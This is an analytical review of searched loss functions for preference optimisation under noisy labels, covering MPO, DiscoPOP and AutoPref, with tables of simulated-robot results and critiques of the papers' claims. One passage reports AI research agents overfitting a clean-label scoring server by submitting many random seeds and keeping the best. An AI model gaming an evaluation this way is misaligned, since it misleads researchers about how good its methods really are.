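DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. MPO replaces the KL divergence with a Bregman divergence, which comes from a convex function h known as the mirror map:

D_h(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ∇h(q) · (p − q)

The Bregman divergence is the height of h at p above the tangent at q. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the curvature of h. If h is the sum of p log p over all outputs, the divergence is the KL divergence, and if h is the sum of p², it is the squared Euclidean distance. Suppose training raises a rare output's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and a common output's from 0.50 to 0.51. The Euclidean penalty is the same for both changes, but the KL penalty is about 39 times as large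 for the rare output.

Alfano and colleagues use mirror maps that depend on a single increasing function, φ⁻¹, applied to each output's probability π. The slope of h with respect to that probability is then φ⁻¹(π). At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective, so the reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same constant c for every output from the same starting state:

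r − β[φ⁻¹(π) − φ⁻¹(π_ref)] = c

Solving for r gives the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. The constant cancels in the difference between two rewards, as the prompt term does in DPO. When φ⁻¹ = log, this difference is the margin z. The proof requires φ⁻¹ to fall to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Otherwise the best model might give some outputs a probability of exactly zero, and the equation would fail for them. The logarithm meets this condition, but the φ⁻¹ for squared Euclidean distance does not.

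MPO also relaxes DPO's assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives DPO its logistic loss. MPO accepts any increasing function g of the reward difference. Suppose a share p > 1/2 of the labels favours output A over output B. A reward difference of m in A's favour has an average score of p g(m) + (1 − p) g(−m). This exceeds the average score of an equal difference in B's favour by (2p − 1)[g(m) − g(−m)], which is positive for every increasing g. So if some reward difference maximises the average score, it favours A. This remains true if every label is flipped with the same probability, below one half, as it does with DPO's loss.

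The argument gives no reason to prefer one g to another, so g has to be chosen by experiment. It also doesn't cover some members of the family. With g(m) = e^m, the score grows without limit in both directions, so there is no best difference, and a model that starts far enough on the wrong side will keep moving in that direction.

With both assumptions relaxed, the two-stage version of MPO first fine-tunes a reference model on the chosen outputs and then maximises

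g( β[φ⁻¹(π(chosen)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(chosen)) − φ⁻¹(π(rejected)) + φ⁻¹(π_ref(rejected))] ).

The loss is this score with its sign reversed. The one-stage version takes the reference model to be uniform, so that every output has the same reference probability and the reference terms cancel. It then adds an SFT term, a part that only raises the probability of the chosen output, as supervised fine-tuning does:

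ψ(π(chosen)) + λ g( φ⁻¹(π(chosen)) − φ⁻¹(π(rejected)) )

The search can therefore change three functions. ψ determines how strongly training imitates the chosen output, φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a reward, and g determines how strongly a pair affects training at each reward difference. Some choices of these functions reproduce known losses, including ORPO and CPO, two hand-designed losses that need no reference model.

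| Loss | Stages | ψ | φ⁻¹ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | two | none | log x | log σ |
| ORPO | one | log x | log(x / (1 − x)) | log σ |
| CPO | one | log x | β log x | log σ |

Other researchers had already generalised DPO with f-divergences, a different family that also contains KL. Alfano and colleagues show that the two families produce the same losses when the reference model is uniform, so their one-stage search covers both. After studying the losses the search found, they also designed by hand a version that moves gradually from the SFT term to the comparison during training.

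### What the search can express

Each of the three functions is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 126 units. The units are divided equally among nine increasing functions, 14 units for each: x, x³, e^x, tanh, the logarithm, the log-odds, and the square, square root and cube root of the positive part of x. The weights can't be negative, so the network's output can only rise or stay level as its input rises. To make sure that DPO and ORPO are within reach, Alfano and colleagues add an adjustable multiple of a known function to each network: the logarithm for ψ, the log-odds for φ⁻¹ and, presumably, log σ for g. (The paper prints a plain logarithm for g, but g has to accept negative inputs, and DPO needs log σ.)

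Because g must be increasing, the search excludes some hand-designed losses. The two-stage family includes rDPO, whose score is log σ(z) plus a positive multiple of z, and the symmetric sigmoid loss, which takes only one tanh unit. It doesn't include cDPO or IPO, because both pull the margin back down once it passes a stopping point. The search could therefore find a loss that levels off, but not one that aims for a finite margin. This limit matters when interpreting one of the paper's main findings, that the searched losses keep increasing the margin after the model already ranks a pair correctly.

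Changing g produced the significant gains, and the new penalties mattered less. When Alfano and colleagues fixed g at log σ and searched only the remaining functions, the two-stage search led back to DPO and the one-stage search led to variations of CPO. Both have the logarithm that comes from the KL penalty.

### One step of the search

Let ζ be all the parameters of the networks that define the loss, and F(ζ) the average true reward of an agent trained with that loss. The search tries to raise F(ζ). Ordinary gradient descent would have to trace each parameter's effect through the agent's entire training run, which takes a lot of memory, and shortening the calculation introduces bias. Alfano and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, which need only the final score of each trained agent.

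One step, or generation, begins with 128 random vectors u, each as long as ζ. Every vector produces two losses, one with parameters ζ + su and one with ζ − su, where s starts at 0.03 and shrinks slightly with each generation. That gives 256 losses, and the inner loop trains one agent with each. On the main task, a four-legged robot that has to learn to walk without using one leg, training makes 12 passes over 1,280 preference pairs in batches of two, or 7,680 updates per agent. The outer loop then runs each agent 100 times in the simulator and averages its reward. The estimated gradient is the average over the 128 vectors of

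u × [F(ζ + su) − F(ζ − su)] / 2s.

Suppose the agent trained with ζ + su earns a reward of 3,100 and its counterpart earns 2,900. Dividing the difference of 200 by 0.06 gives u a coefficient of about 3,300, which pushes ζ in the direction of u. If the rewards were swapped, ζ would be pushed in the opposite direction. Any single comparison is noisy, but the average over 128 of them shows which changes to the loss tend to help. The Adam optimiser then updates ζ, and the next generation begins.

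For the four-legged robot, the search ran for 256 generations and required 65,536 trained agents and about 6.6 million scoring runs. The paper lists nine searched losses for this robot, so if every search ran in full, they trained about 590,000 agents in total. Four NVIDIA L40S graphics cards were enough because each agent is small and the simulator is fast. A search of this size would be impractical if every candidate required fine-tuning a language model with billions of parameters.

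### The clean score in the outer loop

Alfano and colleagues made robustness the target of the search by giving the two loops different information. In the inner loop, the agent learns from corrupted preference pairs and never observes the true reward. The outer loop does not use the labels and scores the agent by the true reward it earns. If a loss makes the agent fit flipped labels closely, the agent performs poorly, so the loss gets a low score and drops out of the search.

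A clean score matters more for some kinds of corruption than for others. If the outer loop had only held-out pairs with 30% of their labels flipped at random, the better of two losses would still score higher on average, but telling the two apart would take about six times as many test pairs. Uniform flips therefore require more test pairs but don't bias the choice of loss, as long as the test pairs are not the training pairs.

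Systematic bias in the labels does mislead the search. In the earlier example of annotators who favour short answers, a model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with 80% of the labels, while one that always picks the shorter answer agrees with 87.5%. An outer loop that scored models against these labels would therefore select the loss whose models best reproduce the bias. With mixed-quality data, even correct labels are not enough. A model can rank two poor outputs correctly and still produce poor outputs itself, so the score has to be based on what the model produces.

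A simulator can provide such a score because a programmer wrote the reward function. There is no comparable function for a language model's answers, except on tasks such as mathematics problems with known solutions. For open-ended requests, a person or another language model has to judge the answers. The person may make errors like those in the training data, and the model may have its own biases.

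*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes a method that learns a weight for each pair rather than a new loss. It includes a proof that if the outer loop has clean labels and the inner loop can fit every pair exactly, the best weights restore the margin that DPO would learn from clean data. In the earlier case where flips reduce a 90% preference for A over B to 74%, the labels for A must count about 3.2 times as much as the labels for B.

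The paper also argues that clean preference labels are often too costly or unavailable. It replaces them with a consistency test, which translates the prompt into Chinese and back into English and checks whether the model still prefers the same answer. The test needs no correct labels, but it can't detect every fault. For example, a model that always prefers the shorter answer would always pass, because rewording the prompt doesn't change the length of either answer.

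Anyone who has the simulator's true reward can train an agent on it directly, without preference pairs. Alfano and colleagues did this to make the agent whose behaviour the others were supposed to learn. A loss found by search in the simulator is therefore useful only if it transfers to settings where the true reward is unknown.

### Losses written as code

Researchers can also ask a language model to write candidate losses, instead of adjusting the parameters of a fixed family. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several established losses and asked it for a new one. If a proposal failed the automatic checks, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. They then used the new loss in place of DPO to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, with all other settings unchanged.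 They scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10, and gave GPT-4 the score before its next proposal.

This search tried about 100 losses. It trained models on an existing preference dataset with no added corruption, so robustness to noise was not a target. The same model wrote the losses and graded the answers, so the outer score was not a true reward. DPO scored 7.888 and the best searched loss scored 7.978, a gain of 0.090. Another DPO model, which Hugging Face had trained with the same recipe, scored 7.810. The difference between the two DPO models was therefore 0.078, almost as large as the gain from the search.

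The loss that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP came sixth among the seven searched losses that they list, with 7.916. They chose it because it did consistently well on tasks outside the search. With z as the margin and L(z) as the DPO loss, its formula is

[1 − σ(z/τ)] L(z) + σ(z/τ) e^(−z), with τ = 0.05.

The factor σ(z/τ) switches from the DPO loss to an exponential loss as z passes zero. Because τ is so small, the switch is abrupt, and the exponential loss is higher than the DPO loss at that point, 1 compared with 0.69. The result is a bump in the curve, which is visible in the gradient weights:

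| Margin | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

At a margin of zero, where every pair starts, DiscoPOP pushes the model towards the rejected output. The weight is negative for margins between about −0.12 and 0.07, and a pair can get stuck at the lower end of that range. A person would be unlikely to derive such an odd shape by hand, but Lu and colleagues suggest it might help by adding randomness or changing the order in which the model learns.

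DiscoPOP is almost identical to DPO at clearly negative margins, where flipped pairs end up, so it does not protect against labels that the model confidently contradicts. PADLL, another loss from the same search, halves the DPO loss whenever the margin is negative. This would reduce the influence of flipped labels, although the search was not designed to produce that effect.

DiscoPOP also shows how closely a searched loss can fit the conditions of its search. Lu and colleagues kept β at 0.05 during the search. In later tests on film reviews, training went poorly when β was 0.01 or lower, and also when it was 2.5 or higher. They suspect this happened because the search used only one value of β. The formula is consistent with this explanation for low values of β. The chosen output has to gain about 1.4 in log-probability over the rejected one to get past the bump in the loss when β is 0.05,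 but about 7 when β is 0.01.

In *AutoPref*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to combinatorial optimisation, in which a network builds solutions to problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The network samples many solutions to each problem, and a program calculates each solution's objective value, such as the length of the trip. Every pair with unequal values becomes a preference pair with the better solution as chosen, so the labels cannot be wrong.

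The search divides the objective into two programs, both written by a language model. The loss program computes the loss for one pair, and the weighting program sets how much that pair counts relative to the other pairs from the same problem. Gu and colleagues searched for the loss first, with all pairs weighted equally, and then kept it fixed while they searched for the weighting. Searching for both at once would have made it hard to tell which program had caused a failure.

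Before any training, the search rejected programs that ran too slowly, produced invalid numbers, changed their behaviour when all costs were rescaled, or gave nearly equal weights to every pair. It also rejected programs whose update did not reverse direction when the two solutions swapped labels. This check would exclude cDPO, a standard method for noisy labels, because beyond its stopping point cDPO pushes the leading output down whichever output is labelled as preferred. The search then tested each remaining program in two short training runs, one from a random network and one from a partly trained network, so that the score would not favour losses that help only at the start. The score was the average reduction in cost compared with a hand-designed preference loss.

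Gu and colleagues ran separate searches for two routing problems and two scheduling problems, then retrained networks with the resulting objectives at the original problem size and two others. In all twelve settings, the objective and weighting found by search gave the best solutions of any preference method. On routes through 100 cities, the average solution was 0.088% longer than the optimum, compared with 0.174% for the best hand-designed preference loss. On the larger of the job-shop problems, with 50 jobs and 20 machines, the figures were nearly the same, at 7.64% and 7.70%, and the main results have no error bars.

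These experiments show that an objective can transfer between problem sizes, but they don't show that it can transfer between types of problem, since each type had its own search. Gu and colleagues argue that objectives should be specific to the task. The objective found for routing would probably cope badly with wrong labels. Its weighting increases, up to a cap, with the gap between the two log-probabilities, whichever solution the model favors, so it gives extra weight to labels that the model confidently contradicts. When costs are exact, such a contradiction is a real mistake by the network, but in noisy data it is more likely to come from a flipped label. The weighting also uses the exact difference in cost, which an ordinary preference label does not contain.

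### Other searches on faulty labels

The search by Alfano and colleagues appears to be the only one published in 2025 or 2026 that looks for a loss by training on deliberately corrupted preference pairs. *Searching for Robustness* (Gao, Gouk and Hospedales, 2021) had earlier used evolution strategies to find classification losses that withstand wrong labels, representing each loss as a polynomial instead of a neural network. Gao and colleagues scored each candidate on its combined performance across several datasets and network designs, because they wanted a loss that others could reuse on new tasks. Alfano and colleagues searched separately for each type of corruption on a single robot, so their outer score did not favour losses that would work elsewhere.

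The most closely related recent work, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, searched for whole training methods. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a much weaker half-billion-parameter model. One of their three tasks was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The label errors were the weak model's own mistakes, which are more realistic than random flips. As in the robot search, the outer score was clean. The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that compared them with those labels.

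The score was 0 for no improvement on the weak model and 1 for matching a model trained on true labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Changing the loss was only one of eleven types of idea the agents explored, and the most successful methods also filtered, reweighted or corrected the labels.

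Some agents overfit even though the score was computed from clean labels. They were allowed unlimited submissions, so they tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. The best method also worked on held-out mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the stronger methods, which estimates a separate error rate for each label, on a production-scale preference dataset with Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They concluded that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the particular data and models used in the search.

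## Simulated robots: searched and hand-designed losses on the same corrupted data

In a simulator, an experimenter can corrupt preference data by a known amount and then measure how well the trained agent performs. *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) used simulated robots to compare searched losses with one hand-designed loss, ORPO. Alfano and colleagues expanded the comparison to eleven existing methods in the version published at NeurIPS in 2025. The figures below come from the 2025 version unless otherwise stated.

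### The walking task and its datasets

The main robot is Ant, a four-legged body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Training starts from an agent that can already walk forward and earns a reward of 6,000. The new task is to walk without using one of the legs, and the new reward function heavily penalises any use of that leg. The original agent earns 1,700 under this function, while a target agent trained directly on it earns 3,900. A good loss should bring the original agent close to 3,900 using comparisons alone.

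Each dataset has 1,280 preference pairs, and each pair consists of two trajectories of 1,000 steps from the same starting state. A simulated judge labels them with the Bradley-Terry model, using the total reward of each trajectory. The datasets differ in where the trajectories come from and what happens to the labels:

- In the base dataset, every pair has one trajectory from the original agent and one from the target agent.
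- The flipped datasets are the same, except that each pair's labels are swapped with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.
- In the mixed-quality dataset, each trajectory comes from one of the two agents at random. About half the pairs compare the two agents, a quarter compare two target trajectories, and a quarter compare two original ones.

Alfano and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of loss and dataset and reported the average reward with its standard error.

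The flipped datasets are easier than their flip rates suggest, because every pair compares the same two gaits. At a flip rate of 30%, about 896 of the 1,280 labels still favour the better gait, and random flips at that rate would almost never give the worse one a majority. By the rule from the rDPO bound, these pairs carry about as much information as 205 clean ones, which should be plenty for telling two gaits apart. When a loss does badly here, the cause is probably not a lack of information.

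### Hand-designed losses

SimPO applies a logistic loss to the likelihood gap minus a fixed target and needs no reference model. Plain SFT trains the policy to imitate the chosen trajectories and doesn't use the rejected ones.

| Loss | Base | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 2,530 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 2,392 | 1,133 |
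| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | 118 | −3,828 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,427 | 2,000 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,500 | 2,841 | 2,359 | 1,953 |
| SFT | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,345 | 2,049 |

None of the six losses reaches the target agent's 3,900, even on clean labels. At 30% flips, DPO leaves the agent worse at the task than it was before training. SimPO is the best of the six on the base and mixed-quality data but by far the worst at 20 and 30% flips, where its agents do something much more heavily penalised than anything in the data. At 10% flips, SimPO's standard error is 752, or a standard deviation of about 3,800 across 25 agents, so some agents probably learned the task well while others collapsed.

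Alfano and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to the SFT term. CPO and ORPO, which include one, hold up better than DPO, IPO and SimPO when 30% of the preference labels are flipped, but do worse on mixed-quality data. The composition of the datasets may explain this difference.

On a flipped pair, a comparison loss raises the probability of the original gait and lowers that of the target gait. The data doesn't limit how far the target gait's probability can fall, and the lost probability may shift to movements that neither agent ever made. An SFT term only raises the probability of trajectories in the dataset, and even the poor ones earn about 1,700. But SFT got only 2,049 at 30% flips, while an agent that copied whole trajectories at random from the chosen ones would average 3,240. The agent picks its actions step by step, so it probably blends the two gaits into one that earns less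 than copying whole trajectories would.

Alfano and colleagues ran DPO for two passes over the data after ten passes of SFT, and ran plain SFT for twelve. Subtracting the SFT row from the DPO row therefore gives the rough effect of replacing two passes of imitation with two passes of training on comparisons. That effect is +241 on the base data, +349 at 10% flips, +185 at 20% and −530 at 30%. The comparisons still help when one label in five is wrong, but they start to hurt somewhere between 20 and 30%.

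On mixed-quality data the advantage is reversed. A quarter of the chosen trajectories come from the original agent, as in a dataset with 25% flips, so the two datasets are nearly equivalent for a loss that only imitates. SFT earns 2,344 on mixed-quality data, against 2,345 at 20% flips and 2,049 at 30%. The datasets are quite different for a comparison loss. When both trajectories in a pair show the original gait, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other largely cancels out, so the pair does little harm. DPO earns 2,766 on mixed-quality data, more than at 20% flips, and SimPO earns 3,117, against 118 at 20% flips.

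The explanation doesn't account for SLiC-HF, another existing loss, which includes an SFT term and still falls to 1,135 at 30% flips, below DPO. It is also unclear how SimPO was trained. In one passage of the paper it follows ten passes of SFT, as DPO does, but another passage attributes its poor results under noise to the lack of an SFT stage.

The one-stage search with g fixed at log σ found variations of CPO that have a coefficient α on the SFT term and a coefficient β inside the comparison. Alfano and colleagues report a low α and a high β for flipped labels, and a high α and a low β for mixed-quality data. They take this as confirmation that SFT terms protect against flipped labels, but a low α puts less weight on the SFT term, so the result as printed suggests the opposite. Either the text swaps the two cases or the search results contradict the explanation.

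### A loss that never stops pushing

Another pattern concerns what a loss does with pairs that the agent already ranks correctly. RRHF, an existing loss similar to SLiC-HF, switches off its comparison part as soon as the chosen trajectory is the more probable one. SLiC-HF waits until the likelihood gap exceeds a threshold. Alfano and colleagues removed the threshold altogether and called the result linear preference optimisation, or LPO. It maximises

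λ log π(chosen) − log π(rejected).

| Loss | Comparison stops | Base | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | at a gap of zero | 2,789 | 2,245 | 1,730 | 749 | 330 |
| SLiC-HF | at a positive gap | 3,255 | 2,478 | 2,329 | 1,964 | 1,135 |
| LPO | never | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 2,705 | 1,569 |

The agent does better in every column when the comparison stops later. With flipped labels, this is partly because of which pairs each loss keeps using. At a flip rate of 30%, seven of every ten pairs push the agent towards the target gait and three push it away. Once the agent ranks the gaits correctly, RRHF drops the seven correctly labelled pairs and keeps the three flipped ones, while LPO keeps all ten, so the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones.

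LPO is close to the linear symmetric loss. If λ were 1, it would be that loss applied to the likelihood gap, and any other λ adds or subtracts an SFT term. At 10% flips, LPO beats every existing method in the comparison by more than 400 points, a large margin for a one-line formula that didn't require a search. But at 20% flips its standard error is 370, and at 30% it does worse than plain SFT.

### Searched losses on their own corruption

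The table below reports results, with standard errors, for each one-stage searched loss only on the kind of data used to find it. f-DPO, the best existing method at 10% flips, is DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of the KL divergence.

| Data used for search and test | Searched, g fixed at log σ | Searched, g free | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% flips | 3,813 ± 47 | 3,724 ± 59 | 3,192 ± 76 (f-DPO) |
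| 30% flips | not listed | 3,417 ± 82 | 2,049 ± 33 (SFT) |
| Mixed quality | 3,153 ± 274 | 3,627 ± 79 | 3,117 ± 185 (SimPO) |

The most striking result is at 30% flips, where the searched loss closes 78% of the 2,200-point gap between the original and target agents, compared with 16% for SFT. On mixed-quality data, the searched loss closes 88% of the gap and SimPO closes 64%. That difference of 510 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real but much less certain than the result at 30% flips. At 10% flips, the searched losses easily beat the existing methods, but LPO had already achieved most of that improvement.

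Two-stage searched losses did worse, scoring 3,490 at 10% flips and 3,202 on mixed quality, with g free in both cases. Alfano and colleagues suggest this is because the two-stage family has no SFT term for the search to adjust.

They also give simplified formulas for two of the one-stage losses. With d as the likelihood gap, and the formulas read as scores to be maximised, the one found on mixed-quality data is

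0.82 × SFT term + 1.7d + 0.33d² + 0.36d³,

and the one found at 30% flips is

0.82 × SFT term + max(1.39d², 0.12d).

The second formula can't be quite right as printed. The term d² also grows when the gap becomes more negative, which would reward the agent for ranking a pair wrongly, and the search only allows increasing functions. If d² stands for the square of the positive part of d, which is one of the search's building blocks, the formula fits the behaviour that the paper describes. The comparison parts then push with these strengths:

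| Likelihood gap d | Found at 30% flips | Found on mixed quality |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 4.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 7.3 |

The loss found at 30% flips filters out mislabelled pairs. Early in training, most of the update comes from the SFT term, and since 70% of the chosen trajectories come from the target agent, the trained agent starts to shift towards the target gait. Correctly labelled pairs then have a positive gap and flipped pairs a negative one. The comparison part of the loss uses only pairs with a positive gap, so the filter becomes more accurate as the agent gets closer to the target gait.

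This strategy is excellent when all the pairs compare the same two gaits and most of the labels are right. It would be risky if some pairs were hard to judge, because the agent would learn nothing from the pairs it ranked wrongly.

The loss found on mixed-quality data doesn't need this filter, because nearly all pairs with a large negative gap are real mistakes by the agent. Its push is weakest near a gap of zero, at about 1.6. Two trajectories from the same agent should usually have similar probabilities, so this shape probably gives less weight to the pairs the agent learns least from.

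The lessons from the search were harder to apply by hand. TA-MPO, the hand-designed loss, shifts from SFT to SimPO's comparison loss during training. With the best of three schedules for flipped and mixed data, it earned 3,443 at 10% flips, clearly more than any existing method. It earned 3,088 on mixed-quality data and 1,988 at 30% flips, both about level with the best existing methods and far behind the searched losses.

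### A second robot

Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to learn to hop from scratch. Its datasets have 5,120 pairs, drawn from an expert that scores 2,100 and a poor agent that scores 900.

| Loss | Base | Mixed quality | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,796 | 458 | 693 |
| IPO | 2,049 | 1,606 | 739 |
| CPO | 2,078 | 1,078 | 1,813 |
| ORPO | 2,022 | 1,039 | 1,710 |
| SimPO | 2,027 | 1,460 | 1,794 |

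These results only partly confirm the ones from the four-legged robot, although Alfano and colleagues say that they confirm them. CPO and ORPO again withstand flips better than DPO and IPO, but SimPO, the loss that collapsed on the other robot, does as well as CPO at 10% flips. DPO has the worst result on mixed-quality data, even though its lack of an SFT term should have helped it there. The authors also call SimPO the only method that clearly beats the poor agent on mixed-quality data, but IPO has a higher score in the same table.

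For Hopper, the NeurIPS version gives results only for existing losses. The 2024 version had searched losses as well, found with g fixed at log σ, and compared each with ORPO on the data used to find it:

| Hopper data | ORPO | Searched |
|---|---|---|
| 10% flips | 1,519 ± 45 | 1,724 ± 43 |
| 20% flips | 662 ± 49 | 1,127 ± 45 |
| 30% flips | 623 ± 29 | 698 ± 26 |
| Mixed quality | 975 ± 51 | 1,099 ± 35 |

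At 30% flips, the search was guided by the true reward but still found no loss that matched the poor agent's score of 900. An agent that starts from random behaviour may not favour the better trajectories early enough for the filter to work, though the fixed g also ruled out that kind of filter. The only change that made a large difference on Hopper was letting the loss vary over the course of training. With that change, Alfano and colleagues' search on mixed-quality data reached 2,032, more than double ORPO's score. So a search does not produce gains as large as those on the four-legged robot for every robot and every family of losses.

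### No opponent built for noise

The comparison includes neither cDPO nor rDPO, so it is too narrow to support the NeurIPS abstract's claim that the searched losses "outperform all known algorithms in the targeted MuJoCo settings". The 2024 version cited the rDPO paper by Chowdhury and colleagues, as part of a debate about how DPO copes with noisy data, but didn't test the method. The R-DPO in the table is a different method, which penalises length and has nothing to do with label noise.

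Also missing is Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) designed for noisy preference data in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They divide such data into low-quality data points and wrongly ordered pairs. This almost matches the division between mixed-quality and flipped datasets, so the robot task would have been a natural place to test Dr. DPO.

The experiment compares losses fitted to a corruption with losses designed mostly for clean data. The fitted losses win, as expected, but the size of the win doesn't show how they would do against a loss built for the same noise. The existing results are only indirect evidence on that question. IPO aims at a finite margin, as cDPO does, and it fell to 1,133 at 30% flips. LPO resembles the form that rDPO takes when the labels are almost pure noise, and it did very well at 10% flips and badly at 30%. But unlike IPO and LPO, cDPO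 and rDPO adjust for the flip rate, and because that rate was known in this experiment, both could have been given its exact value.

### How much of the gap is tuning

Alfano and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of each existing method on each dataset and reported only the best result, which is a fair effort and better than many papers make. They kept the searched losses' hyperparameters fixed during testing. But a single search trained 65,536 agents. At 25 agents per hyperparameter setting, training that many with DPO would take about 2,600 settings, and the paper doesn't say how many it tried.

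The results suggest that the tuning was uneven. In its usual form, R-DPO adds a penalty based on the difference in length between the two outputs. All trajectories here have 1,000 steps, so the penalty should vanish and leave plain DPO. Yet on the base data R-DPO scored 2,606 and DPO scored 3,528, with standard errors of about 60. Differences in tuning or implementation must account for the gap of about 900 points. KTO, which learns from outputs marked as good or bad instead of from pairs, scored 1,534 on clean labels, less than the agent it started from.

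The two versions of the paper also report conflicting results for the existing methods. In 2024 Alfano and colleagues reported that ORPO largely outperformed DPO in all their settings. In the NeurIPS version, DPO beats ORPO on the four-legged robot on every dataset except the one with 30% flips.

The searches with g fixed at log σ provide the best available check on tuning, because they rediscovered DPO and CPO. The rediscovered DPO scored 3,190 with 10% of labels flipped and 2,785 on mixed-quality data, compared with 3,082 and 2,766 for DPO tuned in the ordinary way. These differences are within the noise, which suggests that DPO was already about as well tuned as it could be.

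For CPO, by contrast, the searched version, which is only approximately CPO, raised the reward from 2,967 to 3,813 at 10% flips and from 2,322 to 3,153 on mixed-quality data. Either the ordinary tuning missed much better coefficients, or small departures from CPO's formula have a large effect. Freeing g added another 474 points on mixed-quality data but nothing at 10% flips. The new shape of the loss therefore can't explain the gain at 10% flips, and a well-tuned CPO might have done just as well there.

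The error bars don't settle this, because they show variation across 25 agents trained with one searched loss, not across repeated searches, which might have found different losses. No search was run with g fixed at 30% flips, so the loss found at 30% can't be checked the same way on the corruption it was searched on. However, agents trained at 30% flips with the CPO variant found at 10% earned 3,279, only 138 points less than those trained with the unusually shaped loss found at 30%.

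## Testing a searched loss on corruption it was not trained on

The score of 3,279 is a transfer result, because those agents trained on noisier data than the search had used. Alfano and colleagues tested all their searched losses this way. They kept each formula and its hyperparameters fixed and trained 25 new agents with it on every dataset for the four-legged robot. The table gives the results for the one-stage losses, with standard errors. Each row is one searched loss, and bold type marks the data used in its search. No search used clean data or 20% flips, so those two columns contain only transfer results. (On this task the original agent earns 1,700 and the target agent 3,900.)

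| Data used in the search | g | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | fixed | 3,206 ± 330 | **3,153 ± 274** | 1,319 ± 714 | −1,625 ± 944 | −3,967 ± 382 |
| 10% flips | fixed | 3,789 ± 60 | 3,210 ± 60 | **3,813 ± 47** | 3,280 ± 83 | 3,279 ± 83 |
| Mixed quality | free | 3,560 ± 333 | **3,627 ± 79** | 3,371 ± 410 | 3,230 ± 259 | 2,681 ± 251 |
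| 10% flips | free | 3,861 ± 79 | 3,075 ± 87 | **3,724 ± 59** | 2,845 ± 365 | 1,771 ± 107 |
| 30% flips | free | 3,931 ± 69 | 3,244 ± 55 | 3,834 ± 82 | 3,735 ± 84 | **3,417 ± 82** |
| Best existing method | | 3,683 (SimPO) | 3,117 (SimPO) | 3,192 (f-DPO) | 2,530 (DPO) | 2,049 (SFT) |

This section names each loss after the data used in its search, with g free unless stated otherwise. The 30% loss has a higher average than the best existing method in every column, even though the existing methods were tuned separately on each dataset. On mixed-quality data the lead over SimPO is only 127 points, which is less than its standard error. At 20% flips the lead over DPO is 1,205 points.

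The searched losses could score well for three reasons. If they withstand noise in general, scores would stay high along a whole row. If each loss fits one particular corruption, the bold score would be the highest in its column. If the losses suit this robot task whether or not the data is noisy, they would also help on clean data. In the abstract, Alfano and colleagues describe the losses as "specialized to specific properties of preference datasets", which is closest to the second explanation.

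### General robustness or a fit to one corruption

The clearest comparison is between the 10% loss and the 30% loss, which come from the same family and search procedure. They perform about equally well on clean data and at 10% flips, but the 30% loss is ahead by 890 points at 20% flips and by 1,646 at 30%. At 30% flips, training with the 10% loss barely improves the agent. Its score is 2,090 points lower than on clean data, a slightly larger drop than DPO's. Searching on flipped labels therefore does not guarantee a loss that withstands a higher rate of flips.

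The loss searched at a 30% flip rate also works at every lower rate, including zero, while the loss searched at 10% fails at a higher rate. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer who doesn't know the flip rate should search at the highest plausible rate.

The mixed-quality loss's performance is harder to explain as a fit to one type of corruption. Its search used no injected flips, yet at 30% flips it scored 2,681, which is 910 more than the 10% loss and 632 more than SFT. Both differences are at least two and a half times their standard errors. Evidently, a search on data without injected flips can still produce a loss that protects against them.

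On mixed-quality data, the mixed-quality loss scored 3,627, which is 383 points more than the 30% loss and a difference of four times its standard error. The 30% loss transfers well to other flip rates but less well to this different kind of fault. It closes 93% of the gap between the original and target agents at 20% flips, compared with 70% on mixed-quality data.

At 10% flips, the 30% loss scored highest, with 3,834. The bold scores were slightly lower, at 3,813 for the 10% loss with g fixed and 3,724 for the 10% loss with g free. Every loss with g fixed also belongs to the family with g free, so a perfect search of the larger family could not do worse on its own data. The search with g free therefore probably missed the best loss. Some of the differences between rows may also be luck, since each row comes from a single search. A second search at 10% flips might have found something like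 the 30% loss.

The two-stage family provides a partial check on this. With g fixed, its searches on mixed-quality data and at 10% flips both led back to DPO, and the two resulting losses differ by at most 118 points on any dataset. But searches in this family had little room to produce different losses, so the check doesn't extend to the one-stage losses with g free.

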